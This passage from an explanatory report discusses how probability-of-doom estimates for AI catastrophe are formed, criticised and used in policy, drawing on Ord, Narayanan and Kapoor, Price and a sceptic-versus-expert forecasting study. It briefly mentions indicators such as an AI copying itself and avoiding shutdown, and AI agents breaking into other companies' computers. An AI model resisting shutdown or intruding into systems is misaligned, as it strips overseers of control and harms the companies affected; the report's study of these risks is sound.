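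A flaw rate of one in a thousand is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never are. Arguments about advanced AI have had far less testing than most medicine. The table supposes a 20% chance that an argument is flawed and a 5% chance of doom if it is:

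| What the argument concludes | Share from a sound argument | Share from a flawed one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.008% | 1% | About 1% |
| 10% | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 1% | About 80% |

In the first row, nearly all of the final estimate comes from the possibility of error, which raises it a hundredfold. The middle estimate barely changes, and the very high one falls. The formula is therefore as much a problem for people who are certain of doom as for people who dismiss it.

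It does not solve the problem, though, because somebody has to supply the 5% chance of doom given a flawed argument. If that chance is 0.1% instead, the total in the first row falls to about 0.03%. The most important figure is therefore a guess about what happens if our reasoning is wrong, and we can't use that same reasoning to estimate it. Ord and colleagues accept that such values are very hard to obtain, and recommend looking for a second, independent argument, since two arguments are less likely to both fail than either is to fail alone.

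### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on any probability-of-doom estimate. They say a probability can be justified to a sceptic in only three ways, and that each fails for these estimates.

Probability-of-doom estimates rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases, but nothing in the past resembles a takeover by superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk from a reliable theory, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physics describes the damage. No such theory covers technological progress and government. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the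 reasons that tournament participants gave, they found speculation much like everyone else's.

They argue that a good record on other questions does not make a forecaster's estimate of doom trustworthy, because overestimating rare events barely affects ordinary scores. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, showing that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

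They also suspect the figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Officials may also not know how to interpret the estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on the principle that a state should not use beliefs that reasonable people can reject to justify restricting people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open models. On this view, anyone who wants such restrictions has to justify the probability estimates behind them.

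The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. Rare events make up only 1% of the questions in the example, so most of the forecasts provide no information about the flaw. Someone looking for it would deliberately collect forecasts of rare events. By the rule of three, a forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, none of which happens, is probably overestimating their likelihood. It would still be unclear whether the forecaster's judgement of events such as earthquakes and coups carries over to AI.

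They also conclude that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger of extinction. This may be right, but it is also a judgement about likelihoods, and it has no better reference class than the ones they reject.

### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of these estimates can point out that some of the forecasters have a track record. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than the public. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy further.

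Forecasters have a weaker record on AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change. Their accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term danger, so the record gives no reason to trust the worried forecasters more than the relaxed ones.

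A second defence is the Bayesian one, that a government relies on a probability whether or not it states one. This can be turned into a useful calculation. Imagine a country of 60 million people that values each life at £2 million, so that losing everyone counts as a loss of £120 trillion. The government is considering two measures:

- A £1 billion research programme that would cut the chance of extinction by a hundredth of its present level. It is worth the money if that chance is above 0.08%, because 0.01 × 0.08% × £120 trillion is about £1 billion.
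- A pause in AI development that would cost £200 billion and cut the chance by a tenth. By the same arithmetic, it is worth the money if the chance is above 1.7%.

The median superforecaster (0.38%) and the median AI expert (3%) would both support the research programme, but only the expert would support the pause. The government can therefore approve the research programme without deciding who is right. These conclusions depend on how well the measures work, which is also a guess, and on counting only people alive today.

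The philosopher Huw Price (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without a calculation in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in cold weather. The engineers had no large trials to draw on. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman put the danger at about one in 100. The decision had to rest on disputed expert judgement, and Price thinks AI is the same kind of case.

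Price uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This limit is hard to apply to AI because one "flight" might mean a training run, a released model or a year. Price also considers the familiar objection that such caution would forbid almost anything, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who say those probabilities have no basis.

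Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, while Price puts it on people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe. They disagree less about what to do. Price asks for serious attention to the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept policies that would help even if the danger were negligible. Most research on monitoring AI models would satisfy both sides, but a long pause would not, and the available estimates are too far apart to settle the dispute over a pause.

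### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed only because they had not heard each other's reasons, discussion should bring their estimates closer. Field suggests that something like this explains part of the range of estimates, because many of the AI experts he surveyed had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested the idea in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

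| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger, so the small fall in the group's estimates was not all due to the sceptics' arguments.

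Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer is expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

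Both groups also thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or well-being, the median probabilities were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

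The disagreement rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theory. The worried experts started from what more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones. The two groups studied the same evidence and understood each other but still had no shared basis for one probability, which is how uncertainty in Stirling's sense would look to the people involved.

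The study was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how far apart experts in general are. It also took place before AI agents broke into other companies' computers. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views more than theory would, and the events of 2026 may have shifted them.

### What each kind of estimate can support

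Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, summarise a review of methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards. It found that no method is perfect, and recommended using several and being more open about how each one works. For p(doom), the way people report an estimate matters about as much as the way they produce it:

| Form | Example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
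| Single number | "5%" | Putting the danger on the agenda |
| Range | "0.38% to 3% by 2100, depending on the group" | Measures worth taking at every point in the range |
| Conditional estimate | "A coin flip at full speed, lower if governments slow development" | Choosing between policies |
| Nearer indicator | "Evaluators find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown" | Deciding when to tighten or relax rules |

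A single probability estimate can justify asking for an inquiry, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe is high. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%. That doesn't hold for a measure as costly as the pause above, whose value depends on whether the chance is nearer 1% or 3%.

A range is more useful, provided that readers know whose views it includes. The range from 0.38% to 3% runs from the superforecasters' median to the AI experts' median, so it leaves out at least half of the superforecasters and about three quarters of the experts. A range from the superforecasters' lower quartile to the experts' upper quartile would run from almost zero to 12%, and at the lowest probabilities in that range even the research programme would not be worth the money.

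Conditional estimates avoid a problem that both of the other forms share. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a takeover at 50% if nobody slows AI development and 20% if governments do, and thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will act. The adviser's overall p(doom) is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. If the adviser becomes 90% sure that governments will act, it drops to 23%. A minister who saw only that drop might decide that there was less need to act, even though the estimate fell because the adviser expected the minister to do so. This can happen with real forecasts, since three worried participants gave public attention as their reason for lowering their estimates. A minister deciding whether to slow development needs both the 50% and the 20%, along with the adviser's reasons for each.

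Under Stirling's plural and conditional advice, the minister would also see the sceptics' pair of figures beside the worried experts'. If the worried experts thought that slowing down would reduce the danger from 50% to 20%, and the sceptics thought it would do so from 0.2% to 0.1%, the minister would see that both groups expect slowing down to reduce the danger but disagree about how much.

Forecasts of nearer indicators are the only ones that people can check soon. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such forecasts, but warn that the way a question defines an event can remove most of a forecast's meaning. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as doing as well as graduate students in an exam. An indicator such as a model avoiding shutdown is closer to the danger. A government could not use it to work out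 how likely a catastrophe is, but could decide in advance what to do if evaluators see a model avoid shutdown, which it cannot do with a forecast for 2100.
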